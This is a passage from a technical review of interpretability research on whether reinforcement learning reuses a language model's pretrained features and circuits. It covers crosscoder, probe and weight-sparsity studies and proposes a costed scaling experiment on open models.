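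The ablation is limited evidence of persistence for two reasons. First, the researchers selected features partly because they were active in the earlier model's rare correct solutions, so every candidate existed before RL and the search could not have found a new one. Second, the ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 11.6 points, more than the 1 to 10 points that the paper's short RL runs added under lenient marking, so it must have removed some arithmetic ability that the model had before RL. Running the same ablation on the pre-RL model and subtracting its effect would isolate the part of the drop that comes from losing RL's gain.

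Behavioural tests support reuse more strongly on easy problems than on hard ones. A model in the same paper scored 39.6% on GSM8K before RL and 76.0% after it. Putting a few worked examples in the pre-RL model's prompt raised its score to 74.8%, which reproduced about 97% of the gain without changing the weights. On MATH-500, worked examples reproduced only 36% of the gain. The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues also recovered less of the gain on harder problems.

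When it always chose its most likely token, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The researchers then let the pre-RL model try each of these problems 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. RL made these successes more reliable. But reuse of pretrained mechanisms is most likely on problems that the starting model already solves this often, and the result doesn't show whether it also happens on problems that the model almost never solves.

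### Whether RL adds features of its own

Shi and colleagues addressed this question more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, and separate copies on the same problems with SFT. Each run lasted about 367 steps and produced a checkpoint roughly every 73 steps. They trained a crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model.

Most features had a relative norm near 0.5. SFT produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, while RL produced very few. A crosscoder trained on all three finished models showed the same difference, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

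The text used to train the crosscoders may have lowered RL's count. Half of it was general web text and half was reasoning written largely by DeepSeek-R1. This text resembled the SFT models' own writing, because they had learned to imitate another large model's long solutions. None of it came from the RL models, so a feature that fires only in the kind of solution an RL model writes might never have fired during the crosscoder's training.

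Qwen2.5-7B had more features at the extremes than Qwen3-4B-Base, and Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more distinctive features during post-training. If so, this would matter for frontier models, but the two models also belong to different generations, which could explain the difference.

The study's other main finding is that RL's most distinctive features keep changing. Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm at each checkpoint. Successive lists overlapped heavily under SFT, but under RL they barely overlapped until near the end of training.

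The paper's appendices do not explain how the researchers matched features across separately trained crosscoders either. If they compared raw index numbers, the result is meaningful only if the crosscoders stayed roughly aligned, perhaps because they all started from the same random weights.

The SFT result suggests some alignment. In a dictionary of 16,000 entries, two random lists of 50 would share 0.16 entries on average, so a large overlap would almost never occur by chance. Arbitrary numbering of entries therefore does not explain the contrast between SFT and RL.

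The ranking itself could explain why RL's list of top features is less stable than SFT's. SFT's top features have relative norms close to 1, far from the rest, so small measurement errors would leave the list mostly intact. RL's top features differ much less from the thousands of shared ones, so errors of the same size could replace most of the list. This would also explain why the overlap rises late in training, when RL has had the most time to separate its features from the others. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint would show how much the list varies without any change in the model.

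Shi and colleagues then chose features by their effect across tasks, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. They set these features to zero in the RL models and retested questions that RL had turned from wrong to right. Between 14% and 46% of those answers became wrong again. Both figures came from four-option tests, where a model that had lost all its gains from RL would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Allowing for guessing, the features account for roughly a fifth to three fifths of the newly correct answers.

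Some of those answers may reflect formatting, as in the experiment with tags. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give with five options, and RL raised its score to 50.5%. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% afterwards. The smaller model more likely failed to answer in the expected form than lacked common sense. Scoring format separately from correctness on these tests would show how much of the transfer from mathematics was real.

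### Tool use and a single feature

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) describe an apparently clearer case of a feature created by RL. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with RL to call software tools in a fixed format, but did not examine intermediate checkpoints. Their main crosscoders reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Strengthening one feature from the RL model's part raised that model's rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). In seven of the nine layers they tested, strengthening a single feature gave a gain of at least 35 points.

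The size of the effect does not show that RL built the feature. A reserved entry has no direction in the other model because the crosscoder is designed that way. An ordinary crosscoder, without reserved entries, gained 47.5 points with one feature and needed 33 features to reach 70. The method therefore accounts for some of the effect's concentration in a single feature.

The score also rose without any steering. When the researchers passed the RL model's activations through the same crosscoder, its tool choices went from 19% to 57% correct on a separate test of 100 prompts. They suggest that the crosscoder may discard noise and keep the features that matter for tool use. If so, the RL model was already able to choose tools far better than it normally did.

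The base model went from 0% to an average of 6.8% under the same treatment, although it never produced the required format. This hints that it already had some ability to choose tools before RL, but each crosscoder was trained on both models and could have carried information from one to the other. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that RL installed an ability the base model wholly lacked, and they did not search for prompts that would bring out its best tool use.

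The feature fires on the markers and standard wording around a tool call. This fits the evidence from mathematics that the RL effects easiest to find concern the form of the output. Testing persistence would require steering the base model with the feature's direction, and ablating the feature in the RL model to see whether the gain disappeared. Shportko and colleagues report neither experiment.

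### What happens to old circuits

RL could add few features and still disrupt a model's existing circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 workshop paper that compares endpoints, found that training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions disrupted its circuits more with SFT than with RL.

The paper also reports that SFT learned the new task faster and that RL may have under-optimised it. This weakens the comparison, because a run that learns less would probably disturb the pretrained mechanisms less. Comparing the RL and SFT models at equal accuracy on the new task would show whether RL disturbs those mechanisms less for the same amount of learning.

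Rajani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the weights, which changed more under SFT than under GRPO on the same mathematics problems. They also froze parts of the model to find out why SFT harmed other abilities, but the results were inconclusive.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the connections between a model's parts. An edge, in their analysis, is the path by which the output of one attention or feed-forward block reaches a later block. To estimate an edge's importance, they calculated how much the model's loss would change without it:

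importance of an edge ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving block) · (output of the sending block)

The approximation covers every edge in one forward and one backward pass, whereas removing edges one at a time would take far too long in a large model.

The study compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair was a model that had been through SFT and the same model after further training. The further training used GRPO for two pairs, PPO (an older RL algorithm) for one and DPO for one. On the MATH problems, average edge importance rose in all three RL pairs. For the DeepSeek pair it rose by 4–19%, depending on how much of the solution was analysed. Importance was also less concentrated in a few edges. The DPO pair showed no consistent increase, but it is a single pair with a different starting model, so the difference may not come from DPO.

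The increase was less robust than the paper's summary suggests. On a set of college mathematics problems, the DeepSeek pair's average importance fell at three of the four solution lengths.

The choice of problems is a more serious limitation for the question of persistence. Zhang, Hao and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, so their results describe how RL changed the handling of problems the model could already solve. They also analysed at most the first half of a typical solution. Stronger, more widely spread edges could mean that existing circuits became more active or that new ones formed alongside them. The averages do not identify individual circuits, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The two models also processed different text, since each one's loss was calculated on its own solution.

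### A direction that turned during RL

The result least consistent with stability comes from *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher. Nabi tested whether a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation stays fixed during RL, as at least one RL training method assumes. The study compares only the endpoints, Qwen3-0.6B and a public version of it trained with GRPO on GSM8K.

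Nabi assembled 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The direction in each of the 28 layers is the average activation for the mathematics problems minus the average for the factual questions. Nabi calls the second group factual recall, because a model might answer some of them by reasoning.

After GRPO, the direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 with the direction before training, an angle of about 63 degrees. The lowest value was 0.173, near layer 15. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. These values are well above the roughly 0.03 expected of random directions in 1,024 dimensions, but far below 1. The two models' activations for the same prompt also differed, with the average cosine distance rising from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.511 at the last.

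A newly trained probe separated the two kinds of prompt with 99.75% accuracy before RL and 99.5% after it, so RL did not remove the information that distinguishes them.

This finding and the small feature drift reported in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* come from partly different measurements. Feature drift is the change in how strongly a fixed direction is active, averaged over prompts. Nabi's cosine measures whether the best direction for one distinction has turned. That direction could turn if the model's activations for factual questions shifted, even if the average activation of most mathematical features stayed about the same.

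Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. If a model's activations for the same prompt rotated as much as Nabi reports, a frozen SAE would probably represent them with many different entries. An overlap of 0.716 suggests a smaller change, unless much of the change was in the half of the variance that the SAE didn't explain. The studies also used different models and RL runs, so applying both measures to one pair of checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

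It is also not certain which models Nabi compared. The paper describes the starting point as a custom implementation of the Qwen3-0.6B base model but does not specify the weights. Featherless, a hosting company, lists Qwen3-0.6B as the GRPO model's parent (*x32/Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think*, 2025). That release had apparently already been post-trained, because cmpatino tested it with its thinking mode on and off in *Qwen3-0.6B + GRPO on GSM8K*. If Nabi loaded the pretrained weights from before that stage, the 0.453 reflects all of the developer's post-training as well as the GRPO run.

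A custom implementation could also lower the cosine if it recorded activations at a slightly different point in the network. Loading identical weights into both pipelines would test for this, because every cosine should then be 1.

The direction may have little to do with reasoning. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts separated the groups with 96% accuracy, so the direction could represent the difference between mathematical and trivia vocabulary. Nabi acknowledges this, and also that the apparent change in this one direction could be a rotation of the whole space. Small models that continued training without RL have shown such a rotation, and a simple map made the old probes work again. Nabi's 400 prompts are too few to fit a reliable rotation in 1,024 dimensions, but ordinary text could supply the additional data.

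Narrow training can add a constant vector to every activation. This could explain some of the distance between the two models' activations, but not the change in direction, because the constant cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

For safety work, the most useful test is missing. Nabi trained a new probe for the GRPO model but did not apply the old one to it. The arithmetic leaves room for the old probe to work:

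distance between the groups along the old direction = full distance × cosine

With a cosine of 0.453, about 45% of the distance between the group averages remains along the old probe's direction. The old probe could still separate the groups with a recalibrated threshold if the prompts in each group stay close to their average along that direction. It would fail if they are widely scattered, even though the information is still there. Nabi did not test causes either, so the result doesn't show whether the old mechanism survived RL or was replaced.

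### The studies side by side

To show that pretrained mechanisms produce the gain from RL, a study needs to steer features before RL and ablate the same features afterwards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* comes close, but its convincing steering results are for formatting features, while its convincing ablation results are for arithmetic features. Shi and colleagues tried both interventions on one set of features, but they tested only questions that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and they did not include random features for comparison.

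The table uses the four senses of persistence set out earlier: stable weights, stable feature directions, circuits that keep their original function, and new behaviour that uses old components.

| Study | Model and RL budget | Checkpoints | Sense of persistence tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct; 600 steps, then 2,000 more | 13 in the main run | Directions; new behaviour on old components | Active-feature overlap of 0.716; steering restores the formatting gain but little of the reasoning gain |
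| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B; about 367 steps, at most 6 billion tokens | 5 per run | Directions; new behaviour on old components | Few features exclusive to RL; the changing top 50 may be an artefact |
| Rajani and colleagues | One model; GRPO on mathematics | Several | Weights | Smaller changes than under SFT |
| *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct; RL on science questions | Endpoints only | Old circuits | Less disruption than under SFT, though RL may have under-optimised the new task |
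| Zhang, Hao and colleagues | Three RL pairs and one DPO pair, about 7 billion parameters each | Endpoints only | Use of connections on problems already solved | Usually stronger and more widely spread after RL |
| Shportko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and a public RL version; steps not given | Endpoints only | Whether RL's effect lies in features exclusive to it | One feature adds 65 points in the RL model; no steering test in the base model |
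| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B and a public GRPO version; steps unknown | Endpoints only | Directions | Mean cosine of 0.453, with the information intact |

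## Designing scaling experiments on open models

In a scaling experiment, researchers train a family of models and vary RL compute, model size and pretraining tokens separately. If pretrained mechanisms account for less of the improvement after more RL, the researchers can check whether longer pretraining or a larger model prevents this. Following a single RL run shows when features change but not what the change depends on. Comparing separately developed models doesn't help much either, because they differ in several ways at once, as the two that Shi and colleagues studied did.

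Two existing experiments vary both pretraining and RL, but neither looked inside the models.

### Pretraining and RL in chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess as a small-scale version of the usual training sequence. The researchers pretrained models on human games, encoded with an 81-token vocabulary. They then used SFT to teach each model to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, the model attempted puzzles and earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

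For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the researchers fitted this rule:

accuracy after RL ≈ f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / 10²⁰)

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts human games it has not seen. Models with lower loss reached higher accuracy at the same RL compute. The second function, g, is the accuracy gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grew mainly with the number of pretraining tokens, and model size had a weaker effect.

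If RL gradually replaced what pretraining had built, differences in pretraining should matter less as RL compute grows. In the chess models, however, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and accuracy strengthened slightly, from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. This is mild evidence that pretrained mechanisms persist, but it has two weaknesses. First, the smallest models can have used at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 5,000 steps of RL, so their accuracy at 10²⁰ is extrapolated from a fitted line. Second, better pretraining could help RL build new mechanisms, because a model that succeeds more often has more rewarded attempts to learn from.

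The researchers then examined how RL changed one 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves. They sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and calculated the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the SFT model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%. It also more often raised the probability of a wrong first choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

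Uniform sharpening, which makes every likely move more likely by the same rule, accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the SFT and RL models' move probabilities after 750 steps. RL therefore changed the probabilities more selectively than a general increase in the model's confidence would.

RL may have produced this result without building new mechanisms. A move with a 5% probability appears at least once in about 34% of groups of eight attempts, so RL had examples to reinforce. An existing mechanism for spotting threats might have gained more influence over the final choice. The study measured move probabilities and written traces, not activations, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a new mechanism.

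The researchers released models and data, so someone could now study the models' internals. Their RL budgets reached about 10²⁰ FLOP, while their largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10¹⁹, so some runs probably used more compute for RL than for pretraining. Training a crosscoder on models this small would take very little compute.

The researchers repeated the scaling analysis in mathematics. They pretrained one model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a mathematical web corpus, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Each checkpoint went through a short final phase of pretraining, SFT on worked solutions, and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO. As before, lower pretraining loss predicted higher accuracy after RL, and accuracy rose faster with RL compute in checkpoints that had seen more tokens.

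If every rollout had run to its length limit, the RL compute ratio would have been about 1.1 for the 10-billion-token checkpoint and 0.08 for the 200-billion-token one. The replication covers only one model size and did not repeat the analysis of rare correct moves. Like the chess experiments, it examined only outputs.

### Pretraining exposure in synthetic arithmetic

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the content of pretraining more tightly. They generated word problems from graphs of arithmetic operations, so they knew the number of steps in each problem and could write the same problem about zoo animals or schools. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right.

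In one experiment, the pretraining data contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations but only the simplest school problems, with 2 operations. The researchers varied the share of school problems in this data, then gave every model the same RL, half on zoo problems and half on school problems of all lengths. RL failed to extend the model's ability to school problems when their share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% it succeeded even on those with 20 operations.

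The 1% figure is not a general threshold, because the content of the pretraining data mattered as well as the amount. In another experiment, school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of difficulty. RL then improved performance on them even when the RL data contained no school problems.

It's also unclear whether the share or the number of examples matters. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. In a frontier model's 15 trillion pretraining tokens, a topic would reach that number with less than 0.001% of the data. If the number matters, large models have enough exposure to almost every topic for RL to build on, but if the share matters, they may lack it for many. Zhang, Neubig and Yue kept the length of pretraining fixed, so their results fit either explanation.

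The difficulty of the RL problems also changed the outcome. After RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a model pretrained on problems with up to 10 could solve problems with up to 20 that it had previously failed in 128 attempts. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations barely changed the reward. Researchers who used only the hardest set would have concluded that RL couldn't teach this model anything new.

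Zhang, Neubig and Yue used more RL relative to pretraining than most published studies. They estimate, assuming full-length rollouts, that the ratio of RL to pretraining compute was about 0.4 in the exposure experiment and reached 2 in their longest RL runs. But their evidence comes entirely from written solutions, which they parsed into graphs. Correct answers to the harder school problems often had structures unlike those of the zoo problems, though the model could still have produced them with the arithmetic circuits it learned in pretraining.

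### Features known by construction

An experiment that looks inside a model needs a way to check that it would detect a new feature. The abstract of *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* announces a synthetic benchmark for this, in which the researchers know the target features because they built the task around them. The benchmark would look inside the model, like the rest of the Fixed-SAE Track study. The paper gives neither the benchmark's design nor any results, so the benchmark provides no evidence yet on whether RL can create features.

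One way to build such a benchmark is to pretrain a model on strings of symbols in which the next symbol never depends on whether the string contains more a's than b's. RL then rewards the model for answering "yes" when there are more a's and "no" otherwise. A model that guesses is right about half the time, so almost every group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures, which gives RL a usable signal from the start. If accuracy rises, the model must have begun to use the comparison. The researcher therefore knows to look for that comparison and can count how often the method finds it.

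A probe might detect the comparison before RL even if the model doesn't use it, because attention can average over earlier symbols by accident. The benchmark should therefore test, both before and after RL, whether changing the feature changes the answer.

An SAE's dictionary can fail to recover a feature even when the activations contain it. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large set of artificial activations with known features to measure this failure. They describe it as an easier test than a real language model, since the artificial features are directions by design. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it to compare four types of SAE. With 100 active entries, the TopK type, which Fixed-SAE Track uses, had an average similarity of 0.825 to the true features. BatchTopK reached 0.489, although it explained 89% of the variance.

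This complicates the choice of tools, because BatchTopK removed most of the features that crosscoders wrongly identified as new. The test shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the right features. It used ordinary SAEs and involved no RL, so it doesn't show that BatchTopK crosscoders miss half of what RL adds.

### A design with 48 cells

The design below controls pretraining, as the two behavioural studies did, and adds causal tests inside the model. It crosses three model sizes, two pretraining lengths, four RL compute ratios (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3) and two random seeds, which makes 48 cells.

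Suitable model sizes would be 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with each size pretrained once on 20 billion tokens and once on 200 billion. The token counts should be the same at every size because if larger models also got more tokens, as is usual in practice, the researcher could not tell whether model size or additional pretraining had made a mechanism persist.

Under the 8N rule, 15 billion rollout tokens give a ratio of 1 after 20 billion pretraining tokens and a ratio of 0.1 after 200 billion. Comparing these two cells tests whether persistence depends on the ratio or on the absolute amount of RL. The distinction matters for frontier models, where a ratio of 1 takes about 25 times as many rollout tokens as the largest run in this design.

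The same method can settle whether the number of examples seen in pretraining matters more than their share of the data. The pretraining data should be mostly ordinary text, with several types of synthetic problem mixed in at 0%, 0.1% and 1%. A problem type at 1% of the shorter pretraining run and one at 0.1% of the longer run both provide 200 million tokens. If RL extends equally well to both, the number of examples matters more.

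The 48 cells need only 12 RL runs, because each run continues to a ratio of 3 and the researcher saves checkpoints at the three lower ratios on the way. This works only if the learning rate stays constant after warm-up. With a schedule that decays to zero, each ratio would need its own run, and total RL compute would rise by 37%. The four checkpoints from one run are not independent results, so the researcher should treat the 12 runs as the sample.

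Each repeat of the experiment should use a new random seed for pretraining as well as for RL. If the RL runs all started from the same base model, a chance result of that model's pretraining could look like a general rule.

RL at this scale also needs many problems. With 2,000 tokens per rollout and eight rollouts per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model with the shorter pretraining would attempt about 2.8 million problems to reach a ratio of 3. The chess researchers' mathematics replication had a training set of 24,900 problems, so a run on that set would go through it more than 110 times. Generating new problems avoids this repetition. The problems should cover a wide range of difficulty, because a narrow range would be too hard for the smallest model or too easy for the largest.

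Every cell should get the same measurements:

- the recovered fraction, from steering the pre-RL model
- the share of RL's gain that disappears when the researcher ablates old mechanisms in the RL model
- the share that disappears when the researcher ablates features with no earlier counterpart
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the rate at which the method finds planted features

The last measurement has to be repeated at each model size, because a method that works on a small model can be inconclusive on a larger one, as the ablations in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* were. If a method misses a larger share of new features as models grow, reuse will seem to increase with size even if it doesn't.

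### What the cells cost

Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On H100s, common data-centre chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run takes about 84 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 177,000 H100-hours.

RL at a ratio of 1 uses as many operations as pretraining but takes longer, because generation leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. For the smaller model, it would take another 84 hours if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining, about 340 hours at 10% utilisation, and about 3,400 at 1%. The chess study's figures suggest that 1% is realistic for very small models. Its 2,000 RL steps with 50 million parameters took about 160 hours on H200 chips, which is about 1% utilisation even if every rollout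 reached its maximum length.

These are approximate costs for one seed, in H100-hours:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining | RL to a ratio of 3, at 10% utilisation | RL to a ratio of 3, at 1% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 20 billion | 25 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 200 billion | 250 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 84 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 840 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
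| 3 billion | 20 billion | 250 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 200 billion | 2,500 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

With two seeds, the whole design needs about 104,000 H100-hours at 10% utilisation and 970,000 at 1%. At $2 an hour, it costs roughly $0.2 million or $1.9 million, excluding failed runs and dictionary training. The RL system's utilisation therefore affects the budget more than any design choice, and a team should measure it in a short trial before committing to a grid.

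The 3-billion-parameter model with long pretraining accounts for 63% of the RL budget. A team that cannot run the full design could stop that model's RL training at a ratio of 1, which would save about 40% of the budget. Dropping the longer pretraining runs would save more, but it would remove the comparison that makes the results useful for larger models.

### Why cheap pretraining can mislead

A ratio of 1 is feasible only because the pretraining is so short. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens needs about a two-thousandth of the compute that the 7-billion-parameter model would need to reach it. But short pretraining also changes the mechanisms being studied, which can bias the result in either direction.

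A model with little pretraining has fewer mechanisms for RL to reuse. If it never learned to check its work, RL must either build that ability or improve the model without it, and researchers will report new mechanisms that a better pretrained model would not need. The model may also succeed so rarely that RL barely changes it. Its features and circuits then stay almost the same, and a researcher who measures only their stability will report that the pretrained mechanisms persisted.

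The second problem is easy to detect. With groups of eight, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. It is about 8% when p is 1% and 34% when p is 5%. The researcher should record this share throughout training, separately for each level of difficulty. If it stays near zero and accuracy does not rise, that cell says nothing about persistence and should drop out of the analysis. The share can also fall because the model solves nearly everything, as some of the larger chess models began to do on the easiest puzzles, so the success rate has to accompany it.

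A brief SFT stage can raise the success rate enough for RL to start, and both the chess study and its mathematics replication included one. Every cell should get the same SFT data, because if only the weakest models received it, its effect would be confounded with that of pretraining length.

To detect missing mechanisms, the researcher should use causal tests before RL begins to search the models with long pretraining for mechanisms relevant to the tasks, such as carrying a digit, copying a quantity or backtracking to an earlier step. The same tests on the models with short pretraining then show which of these are absent. If the 200-billion-token models have a working backtracking mechanism before RL and the 20-billion-token models gain one only through RL, then RL can supply a missing mechanism. This result would count against reuse in a frontier model only if RL also built a second version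 in models that already had one.

Researchers should also compare the models on problems where their starting success rates are equal, not only on identical problems. A problem that the 3-billion-parameter model solves half the time may be nearly impossible for the 300-million-parameter one. If RL on that problem adds more new features to the smaller model, the cause could be difficulty rather than size.

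### Which results would carry over to large models

If RL reuses pretrained mechanisms in a model with short pretraining, that would be fairly strong evidence that it also does so in larger models on the same kind of task, because larger models have more mechanisms to reuse. The evidence is weaker for tasks that no small model can attempt, such as hours-long coding tasks, because RL on those may need mechanisms that word problems don't.

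Findings about new circuits are harder to extrapolate from open models to frontier runs. The most informative result would be RL replacing a working pretrained circuit with a new one in the models with long pretraining. One clear, replicated example in a model of any size would disprove the claim that RL never replaces pretrained mechanisms, but it would not show how common replacement is in frontier runs.

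Exact figures are the results least likely to transfer to other models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cautions against treating its scaling exponents, or the proportions of the different policy changes, as predictions for language models. The same caution applies to the 1% exposure figure and would apply to any threshold from the 48 cells. The direction of a trend is more useful. If new features account for 40% of the gain after 20 billion pretraining tokens but 10% after 200 billion at the same ratio, short pretraining probably explains much of the novelty. If the share stays at 40%, that explanation becomes much weaker. Estimating how far either trend extends beyond the tested range is a separate curve-fitting problem.

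With a released base model, the team can partly check its results at realistic pretraining lengths without the cost of pretraining. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, reaching an RL-to-pretraining compute ratio of 0.01 would take about 7,000 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, and reaching 0.1 would take about 71,000. The team should publish a prediction from the smaller models before starting the RL run. If the prediction fails even at 0.01, the smaller models are a poor guide to what happens at a ratio of 1.

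## Deciding which trends can be extrapolated

Most of the RL runs that outsiders have examined used less than a hundredth as much compute as pretraining. A forecast for a run at a ratio of 1 therefore has to extend a trend across at least two factors of ten. A trend is fit for this if it passes four tests:

- It measures mechanisms, or something that experiments have shown to change with them.
- It already covers several factors of ten in RL compute.
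- Researchers know what causes it. If the cause is a training setting, a developer who changes the setting can break the trend.
- It has predicted the result of a larger run that the researchers left out of the fit.

Three trends have enough published data to test: the share of weights RL leaves unchanged, the distance the weights move, and the growth of reward.

### The share of weights left unchanged

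*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL or preference tuning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. More than 8,000 steps of RL left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged in the models checked. If this held at every scale, it would suggest that RL changes the network very little.

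In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found a wider range, with RL leaving between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, depending on the model. The lowest figures, 38.4% for ProRL and 36.3% for its successor, ProRL-v2, come from two long runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both runs therefore changed most of the weights, while three other RL runs from that model left 46–54% unchanged.

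These runs differ in their tasks and settings, so run length may not explain the low figures. But checkpoints from single runs also suggest that more weights change as training continues. Zhu and colleagues saw the number of changed weights grow between steps 240 and 1,200 of one run. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that the share of unchanged weights fell gradually during RL in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

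The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference of up to 0.00001. The smallest change that the usual 16-bit format can store in a weight of about 0.001 is about 0.000008, so their test would miss it. Zhu and colleagues scaled the threshold to the size of the weight, which catches every stored change. They found 54% and 46% of weights unchanged in two public models where Wu and colleagues, using the fixed threshold, found 77% and 70%. Figures from the two methods therefore don't belong on one curve.

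### How rounding hides small updates

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, attribute much of the pattern to rounding. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and rounds it to bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, for computation. An update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight disappears in the rounding. RL's learning rates are so small (typically around 0.000003) that most updates fall below this limit. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient.

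Take a weight of 0.015747. The nearest values that bfloat16 can represent are 0.015625 and 0.015869, so the weight has to move more than halfway to one of them, about 0.000061, before the model uses a different number. That is 1/258 of the weight. Suppose each step raises the precise copy by 0.000003:

| Steps | Precise copy | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015747 | 0.015747 |
| 1 | 0.015750 | 0.015747 |
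| 20 | 0.015807 | 0.015747 |
| 21 | 0.015810 | 0.015869 |

For 20 steps, the update has no effect on the model's output. At step 21 the weight jumps by 0.000122, about 40 times the size of a single update.

If the steps went up and down at random, the weight would need more than 400 steps on average to cross the halfway point. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 that Khatri and colleagues used, it would need 123 steps in one direction or about 15,000 random steps, twice the number in their longest run. The same training signal can therefore produce very different sparsity figures at different learning rates.

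Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to survive rounding. They also found that separate RL runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Both accounts apply in the example above, where rounding sets how far a weight must move, and whether it moves that far depends on how consistently RL pushes it in one direction. Miahi and Belilovsky measured changes between nearby steps, so their 99% figure does not by itself explain why a third of the weights are the same after a long run.

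In both papers, the learning rate affects the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite work in which storing weights at 32 bits mostly removed the sparsity without improving performance. Miahi and Belilovsky expect even coarser formats, such as 8-bit numbers, to hide more updates. If a laboratory trained in such a format and reported that RL changed very few weights, the format might be the reason.

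### What sparsity says about mechanisms

Even when RL leaves most weights unchanged, there is plenty of room for new mechanisms. In one of Zhu and colleagues' own RL runs, on an 8-billion-parameter model, 79.7% of the weights did not change. The remaining fifth is about 1.6 billion weights, more than four times as many as GPT-2 medium has. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that RL changed nearly every weight matrix, and that the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, meaning that they could affect almost every direction in a matrix.

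Two runs with similar sparsity can also learn different things. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained in separate RL runs from the same starting point, and found that their weight changes were almost at right angles in every layer. This is compatible with the overlap in which weights changed, because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Even a small change can bypass a working mechanism, as DPO did in the GPT-2 toxicity experiment.

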